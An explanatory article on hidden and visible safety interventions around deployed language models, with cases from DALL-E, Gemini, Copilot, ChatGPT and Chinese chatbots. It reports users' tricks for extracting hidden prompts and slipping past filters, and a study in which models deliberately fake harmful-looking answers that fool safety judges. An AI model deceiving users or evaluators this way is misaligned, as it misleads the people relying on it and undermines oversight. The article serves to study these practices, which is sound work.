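# Covert and overt safety interventions in deployed language models

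## What makes a safety intervention covert or overt?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, programs that write text in answer to a request. People use these models through chat apps or through an API, an interface that lets a developer's software send requests and receive answers. Either way, the model is part of a larger system, and the company that runs the system (the provider) controls what happens to a request before and after the model processes it. A *safety intervention* is any step a provider adds around a model to prevent or limit an answer the provider considers harmful or forbidden. The intervention is *overt* if the provider shows it to the person affected when it happens, and *covert* if not.

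An intervention can be covert or overt regardless of how strict it is. For example, a provider can overtly block a request or covertly add one sentence to a prompt.

### The path of one request

Suppose a woman uses a coding assistant that a company has built on a provider's API. She asks why her program crashes when it opens certain damaged image files, and how to fix it. Her request is harmless, but crashes like this sometimes point to a flaw that an intruder can exploit, so a safety system may well mistake her question for the start of an attack.

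Before the user's message, the model receives a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions that the developer or provider writes and the user usually never sees. These often include safety rules. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* offers developers a sample list of forbidden topics, from insults to malware, with a fixed sentence for the model to give when a prompt touches one of them. A provider can also add instructions for a single request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls this "response steering". If the company's software detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, it can add instructions to the system prompt. The post does not mention notifying the user. *Prompt rewriting* changes or adds to the user's text before the model reads it. Adding an instruction to the system prompt leaves that text intact but can change the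 answer just as much.

A *classifier*, a program that sorts requests or answers into categories, usually decides which requests get this treatment. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about its model Claude Fable 5, describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that look for potentially harmful tasks and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check stored memory, uploaded files and web search results as well as the latest message, so a passage in a file can trigger a block even when the typed question would not. Classifiers don't always sit in front of the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design in which a probe that needs little compute screens the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive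 classifier, which examines the question and answer together.

The router comes next and picks the model that will answer. In a *fallback*, a different and usually less capable model answers a flagged request. In *silent substitution*, the provider answers with a model other than the one selected and does not say so.

A *refusal* is a response that openly declines all or part of a request. Providers also train models to hold back less abruptly. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 to give "safe-completions", which stay safe and high-level where a detailed answer might help someone do harm. This kind of training isn't a step added around the model, so it doesn't meet the definition of a safety intervention, although a user who gets a vague answer can't easily tell why it is vague. A provider can also alter the model while it runs, either by using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to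 the model's internal activity to push its behavior in some direction, or by switching in a small set of extra trained weights. Either technique can produce *silent degradation*, which means deliberately giving a worse answer while presenting it as a normal one.

An *output filter* then checks the generated text and can block, cut or replace it. Finally, the provider fills in every labeled field of a response object and sends it back. These fields hold the text, the model's name, the reason the text ended and a count of what the customer will pay for.

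At this last step, whether an intervention is covert starts to depend on who "the person affected" is. The small company's software receives the whole response object, but the woman with the crashing program sees only what the company's app displays. If the provider accurately reports a fallback and the company leaves the report out of its app, the intervention is overt to the company but covert to her.

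### That it exists, that it happened, and why

A provider can disclose that a kind of intervention exists, that it was applied to a particular request, and why. In practice, providers sometimes disclose only some of these.

*Policy-level disclosure* is a published statement that a kind of intervention exists, without saying when it is applied. *Instance-level notice* is a message or data field indicating that a particular request was affected. ChatGPT's safety router in 2025 had policy-level disclosure without instance-level notice. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. When testing began, The Decoder reported that users got no notice of a switch. After users complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system switched models message by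 message and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). By the definition above, the routing was still covert because nothing appeared at the moment of the switch, but it was a mild form because a user who suspected a switch could find out by asking.

In the best-known example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and wrote in its system card (the technical document published with a release) that it would limit the model's help with building advanced language models, by means that would "not be visible to the user". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the passage in full, including the company's estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The policy was public, but each intervention was covert, because a user who had read the system card still could not tell whether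 a particular answer had been weakened.

A provider can disclose an intervention without giving the reason for it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an API field for the policy area behind a refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio". The field is empty when a refusal fits no named area, so the developer learns that the provider intervened but gets no category to act on.

A provider can also disclose nothing about an intervention. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company could switch such interventions on and off quickly and aim them at a small group or even one person, and that outsiders would find this much harder to notice than a change in a model's published training goals.

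### One flagged request, six outcomes

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the question about the damaged image files. The table shows the result under each of six interventions. Its field names come from Anthropic's API. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that the value `end_turn` marks an answer that ended naturally. The entries for refusal and visible fallback follow the company's documentation, as does the entry for the reported version of the output filter, which Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* covers. The remaining entries are hypothetical and show what a log would contain if a provider intervened and left every field at its ordinary value.

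| Intervention | What the user sees | What the developer's log records |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | A message declining the request | `stop_reason: "refusal"`, category "cyber", no text |
| Visible fallback | An answer, a notice of the switch and the name of the model that answered | The second model's name and a block marking the handoff |
| Prompt rewriting | A normal-looking answer, perhaps general advice on checking files | Her original question, the selected model's name, `end_turn` |
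| Output filtering | An answer that breaks off, or a stock message in its place | If reported: partial text and `"refusal"`. If not: the altered text and `end_turn` |
| Silent substitution | A normal-looking answer from a different model | Her original question, the selected model's name, `end_turn` |
| Silent degradation | A normal-looking answer with a poorer diagnosis | Her original question, the selected model's name, `end_turn` |

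Prompt rewriting, silent substitution and silent degradation leave the same log entry as an untouched request. A developer who gets a complaint about a bad answer can search the log for refusals and fallbacks, but not for these interventions. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on auditing APIs, states that when a provider swaps models on only some requests, the swap "is invisible in any single response".

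The table also shows that most of these techniques need not be covert. A provider could attach a notice to a rewritten prompt or a filtered answer. Only silent substitution and silent degradation are covert by definition, and silent substitution becomes a visible fallback if the provider adds a notice.

### Why many flagged requests are harmless

A *false positive* is a harmless request that a classifier flags. When harmful requests are rare, even a very good classifier can produce more false positives than correct flags.

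If 100 of a million requests are harmful and a classifier catches 95% of them, it makes 95 correct flags. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries during a month in which its newer classifiers ran on traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, the classifier would also flag about 500 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so 84% of its roughly 595 flags would be wrong. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers had raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, there would be about 3,800 false positives, and nearly 98% of flags would be wrong.

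In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $s$ the share of harmful requests the classifier catches, and $q$ the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + q\,(1-\pi)}.$$

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, expresses the same relation through the ratio $s/q$. If 1% of cases are true ones, a tool must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one for at least half its flags to be right. If one case in ten thousand is true, the required ratio is 9,999. The classifier in the example has a ratio of 1,900, which is excellent but still far below that requirement.

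The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are assumed to be. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the same classifier would be wrong in only about 5% of its flags. A narrow service with many hostile users might receive harmful requests that often. For a general assistant that people use for homework and spreadsheets, the lower rate assumed earlier seems a better guess.

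Providers also choose to make some of these errors. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, a buffer it calls a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made the margin for Fable 5 larger than in any earlier launch, and the classifier it added in late June 2026 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as in the example of the damaged image files. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, so most of the earlier fallbacks had probably been triggered by requests that Anthropic was now willing to allow.

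Published false positive rates can leave out blocked requests from well-meaning users. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier flags content outside the scope it was built to catch. A vaccine researcher's question about growing a pathogen may fall within that scope, and if it does, blocking it counts as correct even though the researcher meant no harm.

Whether an intervention is covert or overt matters most to ordinary users when it is a false positive. The people behind those 500 wrongly flagged requests can rephrase, complain or go to a competitor if the provider shows them the intervention, but if it is hidden they don't know they have anything to complain about. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that hiding interventions also hurts the provider, because complaints about visible refusals had helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise.

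### Changes that have nothing to do with safety

An answer may be worse for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) list reasons why a provider might swap models without telling anyone. A smaller model costs less to run, as does a quantized one, which stores its numbers at lower precision. The requested model may also be overloaded. These swaps are not safety interventions, because their purpose is not to limit a harmful answer, but to the customer they look like silent substitution for safety reasons.

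Accidents can look the same too. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, and had told users so inside the product. A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had once sat idle for more than an hour. And a new line in the system prompt lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. Like response steering, this line added an instruction that the user did not write, but its purpose was to make answers shorter. Because the changes affected different users at different times, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

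"We never intentionally degrade our models," Anthropic wrote in that post on April 23. Less than seven weeks later, it launched Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to degrade the model for a narrow class of requests. The April statement may well have been true when Anthropic made it. But the bug and the safeguard differed in whether Anthropic intended the degradation, and a user who got a bad answer could not tell that from the answer alone.

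Some developers guard against unannounced changes by requesting a *snapshot*, a fixed, dated version of a model. A snapshot fixes the model, but the classifiers, router and filters around it can still change. Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 before the model's return on July 1, 2026, and updated its biology classifier in August. The question about damaged image files might have passed in early June and triggered a fallback in July, even though both requests named the same model.

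## What happens when a system rewrites the user's prompt?

The software that rewrites prompts is separate from the model, so using a fixed model snapshot doesn't stop it from changing either. The simplest systems use a rule. For example, if a request describes a person without giving a race or gender, a few lines of code can add a word specifying one to the end. Other systems pass the request to a second language model, which rewrites it according to the provider's instructions. Either way, the generating model receives only the edited text.

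Much of the public evidence about rewriting comes from image generators, where an added word can become visible in the picture.

### DALL-E 2 and the unfinished signs

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced "a new technique" to make its image generator DALL-E 2 show a more diverse range of people. According to *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company applied it "at the system level" when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI presented the change as part of its safety work but did not explain what the technique was.

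Users worked out the same day that OpenAI was adding words to their prompts. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", so that any words OpenAI added to the end would appear on the sign. He got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried similar prompts, and one for a stick figure in front of a text sign produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (New Scientist, 2022) reports that a spokesperson then confirmed to the magazine that OpenAI modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population".

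The trick worked because OpenAI simply added the extra words to the end of the prompt and because DALL-E 2 could draw short words legibly. It would probably have failed against a system that rephrased the whole prompt.

Offert and Phan object that OpenAI changed the user's words and left the model as it was. If so, the 12-fold improvement applies to DALL-E 2 with the added words, and outsiders could not use it to judge how biased the model itself was. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute similarly complained to New Scientist that without transparency, the public can't easily assess how much bias a model has inherited from online content.

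### DALL-E 3 and Gemini

OpenAI disclosed that it used a language model, ChatGPT, to rewrite users' prompts for DALL-E 3, released in October 2023. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists "Prompt Transformations" among the safety measures. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and gave people specific attributes when the user had not. It also added detail to vague requests to make the pictures more interesting, so one rewrite could serve both safety and style.

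OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change what a prompt meant. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. The company also tested how well different setups followed its guidelines for rewriting. Its adjusted instructions to ChatGPT scored 64.0, and a second pass by GPT-4 raised the score to 75.3. These scores are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI launched without the second pass, citing speed and user experience among its reasons.

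Developers who used DALL-E 3 through the API received the rewritten prompt with the image, in the `revised_prompt` field. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which covers the version of DALL-E 3 sold through its Azure cloud service, gives an example. The six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became an 86-word prompt that added a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. These additions might well have pleased someone who wanted any nice picture of Seattle.

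Google added image generation to the Gemini app at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and Gemini seemed to refuse to depict white men. Google paused the generation of people on February 22. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

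Raghavan did not mention Gemini's rewriting of user prompts, but Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributed the failure to it. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that, about two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev shared a prompt that made Gemini reveal the text it submitted for image generation, and observed that Google's edits explicitly added ethnicities. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* describes a test in which ImageFX, another Google tool that used the same image model, Imagen 2, produced historically accurate pictures.

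This evidence makes rewriting the most likely cause of the historical errors, although Google's post doesn't confirm it and ImageFX may have differed from Gemini in other ways. Raghavan's word "tuning" doesn't rule out rewriting, since OpenAI also wrote that it had "tuned" ChatGPT's rewriting for DALL-E 3. A rule that applies when a prompt omits race or gender would also produce this kind of mistake. It would apply to "German soldiers in the 1930s", which names no race, even though the historical context implies one.

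Rewriting explains the refusals less well. Platformer blamed it for those too, but adding ethnicities to a prompt should produce a wrong picture, not a refusal. Raghavan's separate explanation, excessive caution, seems to fit better.

### An experiment on the cost of rewriting

These cases don't show how much rewriting harms people with ordinary requests. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured this in two preregistered experiments, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. An earlier version was titled *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*.

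In the first experiment, run in December 2023, each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned another $8. The researchers recruited 2,059 people and analyzed the results of 1,893. They randomly assigned each person to one of three systems without saying which:

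- DALL-E 2
- DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting by GPT-4
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged

To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and compared each with the target. They used CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. On this measure, DALL-E 3 without the usual rewriting beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164. With rewriting, it beat DALL-E 2 by only 0.0069. The share of the improvement lost to rewriting was therefore

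$$1 - \frac{0.0069}{0.0164} \approx 58\%,$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. In absolute terms the loss was modest, because the whole improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 was only about 0.19 standard deviations.

The researchers also ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 and found that the model alone accounted for about half of the improvement. The other half came from the participants, who wrote 24% longer prompts for the better model and more often refined what they had already tried. GPT-4's edits interfered with the participants' work because they often added details that weren't in the target or changed the participant's phrasing, so a careful correction might not reach the image model intact.

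In the second experiment, in mid-2025, participants had no target to match. They designed a logo from a short description, and a language model judged which of two logos fit the description better. Among 1,857 people, rewriting changed DALL-E 3's advantage by a statistically insignificant 3.2%, with a confidence interval from −5.6% to 12.1%. So rewriting seems to do the most damage when the user wants something exact, as people often do in technical work, although Jahani and colleagues tested only images.

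The 58% loss reflects GPT-4's rewriting in general, not just its safety edits. The targets were pictures for business, graphic design and architecture, so GPT-4 had little reason to remove anything for safety, and most of the loss probably came from its embellishments. The true loss may be somewhat larger, because GPT-4 still edited some prompts after being told not to. No group saw its rewritten prompts, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss people would have recovered if they had.

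### Reminders inserted into chats

In text chat, a provider can add its own text to a user's message without changing what the user wrote. Anthropic's best-known example is the "long conversation reminder", which the company appends to the user's message in long chats. In a version that circulated among users, the reminder told Claude to look after people's wellbeing, to skip praise for the user's question and to avoid emojis unless the user asked for them. The model still reads the original message, so less of it is lost than when DALL-E 3 rewrites a prompt.

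However, the added text arrives inside the user's turn, where a user could also type a fake reminder. Anthropic addresses this problem in its system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which appears on the French-language page *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious with tagged text in the user's turn and says it will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions. Claude can therefore treat any "reminder" that loosens the rules as a forgery.

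Users noticed the reminder because Claude's manner changed partway through a conversation. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald complains that the reminder turned Claude from a partner into a hostile critic while the user watched, and concludes that safety mechanisms should stay invisible. But Fitzgerald is objecting both to the change in tone and to its cause being visible. If the reminder had been hidden, Claude's tone would still have changed, and users would not have known why.

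Something like that happened in May 2026, when Claude kept telling people mid-session to go to sleep. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that hundreds of Reddit users had reported the behavior and that nobody, apparently including Anthropic, fully understood it. It may have had nothing to do with a reminder, but users had no way to check.

Anthropic now discloses that it uses reminders, but it doesn't give notice each time it sends one. The Opus 5 prompt, dated July 24, 2026, names six, including a "cyber_warning" and an "ethics_reminder", and explains that Anthropic may send them when a classifier fires or another condition is met. It doesn't give their wording. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5, whose methods included prompt modification, was also disclosed as a policy without notice in individual cases.

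The published prompts are also incomplete. Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations. Claude described detailed rules that were missing from the published prompt and attributed them to blocks of text that Anthropic adds depending on which features are on. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but Claude's account fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

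Users of other chatbots generally have less information. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (April 2026), Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

### What a user can correct

The `revised_prompt` field let developers find faults they would otherwise have had to guess at. In *A few Dall-E-3 feature requests*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes asking for a series of photographs and running into a problem with illustrations. The developer could see from the rewritten text that this happened because the rewriter had changed "color photograph" to "colorful image". Without the field, the developer might have blamed the image model and kept adjusting a prompt that was already clear.

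Developers also used the field to test ways around the rewriting. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, developers could not turn the rewriting off but could ask for the prompt to be used "AS-IS". In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer reports trying two suggested wordings. One left the prompt unchanged, but with the other, a short request for a painting of a sunflower with bees came back as a long paragraph that compared the leaves to knights guarding a castle.

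Seeing the rewritten prompt did not give developers full control, because it arrived with the finished image, too late to prevent a bad edit, and the rewriter could produce a different version the next time. The developer with the missing photographs asked OpenAI for a way to see the expanded prompt before generating an image and a way to send a prompt unaltered "after safety checks". The second request seems sensible, since a provider could keep the edits it needs for safety and let the user decline the rest.

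When the provider hides the new text, a general policy statement can still help a little. OpenAI had announced that its DALL-E 2 technique applied to prompts that didn't specify race or gender, so a user who wanted a particular kind of firefighter could say so and avoid the added words. Someone who knows that long conversations trigger a reminder can start a new conversation. But these remedies only work if the user suspects the right cause, and they don't help with an edit like the loss of the word "photograph", which no policy statement would have predicted.

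By late 2026, part of this record describes a model that is no longer available. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on March 4, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3* page lists the model as shut down and recommends GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst instead. OpenAI's image API reference still includes `revised_prompt`. Microsoft tells customers that prompt transformation isn't available for models that don't return the field. Google has moved some of the interpretation into the image model. Its *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)* describes a default "Thinking" process in which Gemini 3 Pro Image refines the composition before generating the picture. With that design there may be no separate rewritten prompt to return, and a developer trying to find where a word was dropped would need to see the model's reasoning.

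## What happens when a filter removes or replaces the answer?

An output filter acts on what the model has written rather than on the user's prompt. Because some or all of the answer already exists by then, the provider has to decide whether to replace it with an error message, a stock refusal, a different answer or nothing.

The simplest output filter is a word list, which blocks any text containing a listed word or name. It is fast and predictable, but it treats a name in a death threat the same as that name in a list of conference speakers. A classifier that runs on the finished text can use context, though it still makes mistakes. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* describes a study that tested real television scripts against content filters and found that 69% would not have passed, including some rated PG.

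A filter can also discard one finished text and pass along another. GitHub describes such a filter in Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types. When the filter is on, Copilot compares suggestions longer than about 150 characters with an index of public code on GitHub, discards any match and moves to the next suggestion in the queue. This filter is meant to avoid copying, so it isn't a safety intervention, but a provider could handle harmful text the same way.

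### Why an answer can appear and then vanish

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chat app providers usually stream them to the user's screen in small chunks as the model generates them. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) recorded Alibaba's chatbot Qwen sending the start of an answer as "The Opium" and then "Wars were".

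Streaming forces a choice between speed and safety. Suppose a model writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second. If a classifier waits for the whole answer, the user looks at an empty screen for 12 seconds. If it checks blocks of 50 tokens before releasing them, the first words arrive after about a second, but the classifier has to assess each block without the text that follows. The provider can also display the text immediately and check it in parallel. This causes the least delay, but if the classifier flags the answer at token 500, the user has already been reading for nearly ten seconds, and the app can only delete the text from the screen.

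### The hidden word list in GitHub Copilot

Copilot's early word list left the user with no suggestion, rather than showing text and then removing it. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a GitHub discussion, developers complain that the tool stopped helping with code that dealt with gender. One suggested putting "x_" in front of the word to get around the problem. Another worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary categories in a customer database. This developer blamed a list of banned words, but Copilot displayed no message that could confirm it.

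Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, had better evidence that such lists existed. In 2021 he found that Copilot came with a list of 1,170 entries, which GitHub had stored as hashes. A hash is a code that can't simply be converted back into the original word. But the same word always gives the same hash, so an outsider can hash many likely words and see which results are on the list. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list applied to both what developers typed and what Copilot generated. Besides offensive terms, it contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

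Copilot could therefore have stopped making suggestions when a developer writing a menu of countries reached Israel. Dolan-Gavitt's reconstruction makes the complaint about "gender" plausible, although it doesn't prove that a list of blocked words caused that particular failure. The intervention was covert because a blocked suggestion looked the same as Copilot having nothing useful to suggest, which often happens with programming assistants.

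### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media reported that the chatbot answered "I'm unable to produce a response", displayed an error and ended the chat. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect.

Users tried to get around the block. One asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, and the error still appeared. The filter was probably checking the output, because the name was spelled normally only in the answer ChatGPT was about to give.

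Some users connected the block to David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, and 404 Media counted five threads about the name on Reddit's conspiracy forum. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* found no evidence of a connection. An article in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter outside the model. It suggests that the practice began in 2023 with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT made about him. Such a filter would keep ChatGPT from inventing damaging claims about a person who had complained.

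The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that OpenAI didn't answer the newspaper's questions, and that "David Mayer" appeared to work again by Tuesday, December 3, while other names still caused errors. OpenAI then said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. So the users who suspected a name filter were right, and nobody has substantiated the Rothschild theory. OpenAI's explanation covers only that one name, but the wish to avoid false claims about real people seems a good explanation for Hood and perhaps for the professors.

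The filter was easy to abuse. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type inside a picture of a math equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who hadn't noticed the faint text would not have known why.

### DeepSeek's vanishing answers

Users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek could see its filter replace answers. Fortune (2025) reported that when someone asked DeepSeek's R1 model about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square in January 2025, the app began typing out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and wrote, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Questions about the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang led to the same replacement.

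DeepSeek did not block answers consistently. Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer* describes a request for secret ways to fund protests in Tibet. DeepSeek displayed a complete answer, which mostly urged the user to obey the law, and then replaced it. When the testers sent the same request in a new chat, the full answer stayed on screen.

Observers inferred that a separate filter was overruling the model, and Ablove and colleagues confirmed this by examining the data that DeepSeek's server sent to the browser. In March 2025, they put 80 politically sensitive questions to five Chinese services, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each. They recorded what appeared on the screen and decrypted the network traffic. DeepSeek's server normally set the finish-reason field to `stop` at the end of an answer, but set it to `content_filter`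 when the filter intervened.

The traffic also showed that DeepSeek and Qwen had sent, on average, almost the entire answer before their filters cut it off, though users did not get to keep that text. In one test, Qwen's server answered "Who is the leader of China?" with a full reply naming Xi Jinping, while the screen showed a message about a connection problem and a "content security warning".

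The table shows how many questions each service blocked at least once, whether before or after the model began to answer, and what the user saw if the filter removed an answer in progress.

| Service | Questions blocked, of 240 | What the user saw when the filter removed an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | A fragment of the answer, sometimes only a word or two |
| Kimi | 117 | Sometimes a glimpse of the answer, then an error message |
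| DeepSeek | 88 | Sometimes a glimpse of the answer, then an error message |
| Qwen | 62 | Sometimes a glimpse of the answer, then an error message |
| Doubao | 14 | A refusal that looked like a normal reply, with a pop-up suggesting another subject |

The question filters on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions in all five runs, but their answer filters were much less consistent. Of 349 queries whose answers the services blocked at least once, they blocked only 29 every time. An output filter reacts to what the model writes, which changes from run to run. A question about China's leader is an exception because nearly every answer includes the same name. The Tibet request that worked on the second try was therefore fairly typical, and a user who tries a question only once learns little about whether the subject is off limits.

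It is less clear how DeepSeek's filter recognizes a forbidden subject. In *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords*, Gazzetta draws on hundreds of questions about labor rights and concludes that DeepSeek blocks certain meanings, whatever words the user chooses. Ablove and colleagues instead found that the five services still relied on "traditional, dated blocking strategies". Both findings could be right if a filter handles some subjects and the model's training handles others.

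Even without a filter, DeepSeek's models withhold some answers. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the service in Ablove's experiment, on 10,030 prompts that had triggered censorship in R1. V3 openly refused 48 of them. It answered another 1,296, or about 13%, with template-like text that was positive about China and didn't accurately answer the question. Removing the filter would therefore expose some of the missing answers, but it wouldn't change these refusals and template-like responses.

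### Harmless answers that look harmful

A model can also appear to comply with a request but make its answer subtly wrong or otherwise useless. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models respond to harmful requests this way, giving answers that only sound dangerous.

Deliberate errors are hard to tell from honest ones, so the researchers had each model state its choice before it answered. According to PaperNotes, a site that summarizes research papers, the system prompt told the model that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once in responding to the request. The model could fake an answer, refuse or truly comply, and the prompt gave an example of each. The model reasoned in a scratchpad, picked an option and then wrote its response.

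Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 80 models, and many of the leading ones faked answers. Results varied widely even among models from the same company. At xAI, Grok-3 almost never faked an answer, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. The researchers checked whether the type of training, the use of step-by-step reasoning or a general tendency to lie explained the pattern, and none did. More capable models weren't reliably more likely to fake answers, but they were better at it.

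We can't tell from these choices how often the models fake answers in everyday use, because the system prompt, unlike an ordinary user's prompt, described faking as an option and ruled out satisfying all three values.

A second experiment tested whether automated judges could spot the fakes. Safety researchers use such judges to count how often an attack extracts harmful information from a model. This time, the researchers explicitly told the models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They removed open refusals and gave the remaining answers to eight judges. The fakes fooled all eight judges, and more capable models generally fooled them more often.

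The judges failed because they could detect that a text looked like instructions for making a chemical weapon, but not whether the chemistry was right. Even judges designed to score usefulness separately from willingness to answer made this mistake. A safety test may therefore record a successful attack when the attacker got nothing useful. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, seemed to do best, but only because it also missed a lot of harmful text.

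The researchers had more success with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity as it writes. On three open models, probes flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and less than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. To check that the probes were detecting dishonesty, the researchers also used math problems with harmful-sounding themes, whose answers they could verify. Pushing a model's internal activity along the direction the probe had learned varied the share of deliberately wrong answers between 5% and 96%. But someone using a commercial chatbot can't run such a probe, because they can't see the model's internal activity.

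A provider could request the same behavior in a system prompt. It would then be a safety intervention, in this case silent degradation, rather than a habit learned in training. Panfilov and colleagues tried this as a defense against software that automatically searches for prompts that break a model's safeguards. The software selected prompts that a judge scored as successful, but the probes classified 96% of the resulting answers as fake. The same instruction could mislead the woman from the earlier example, who asked why her program crashed on damaged image files. If a classifier wrongly flagged her question, she could get a confident explanation of a bug that didn't exist.

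Developers can also get a similar result without asking for it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained to avoid setting off probes for harmful content. The selected versions trained with continuously updated probes openly refused in at most 1% of responses. The models instead changed the subject, produced garbled text or engaged in "pseudo-compliance", giving answers that seemed to fulfill the request but contained no usable instructions.

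### What a user can learn from each

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes "hard censorship", in which a model refuses or gives a placeholder, from "soft censorship", in which it leaves out important parts of an answer. An answer cut by a filter is a case of hard censorship, and it gives the user something to investigate even when the accompanying message is misleading. ChatGPT's users saw only a vague error, but within days they found several blocked names by trying one after another. A developer may have more information if the API has a field that reports a filtered answer.

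Some cut-off answers are easy to mistake for a technical fault. A slow browser could have caused Baidu-Chat's fragments, and Ablove and colleagues ruled that out only by checking that the same questions repeatedly produced fragments.

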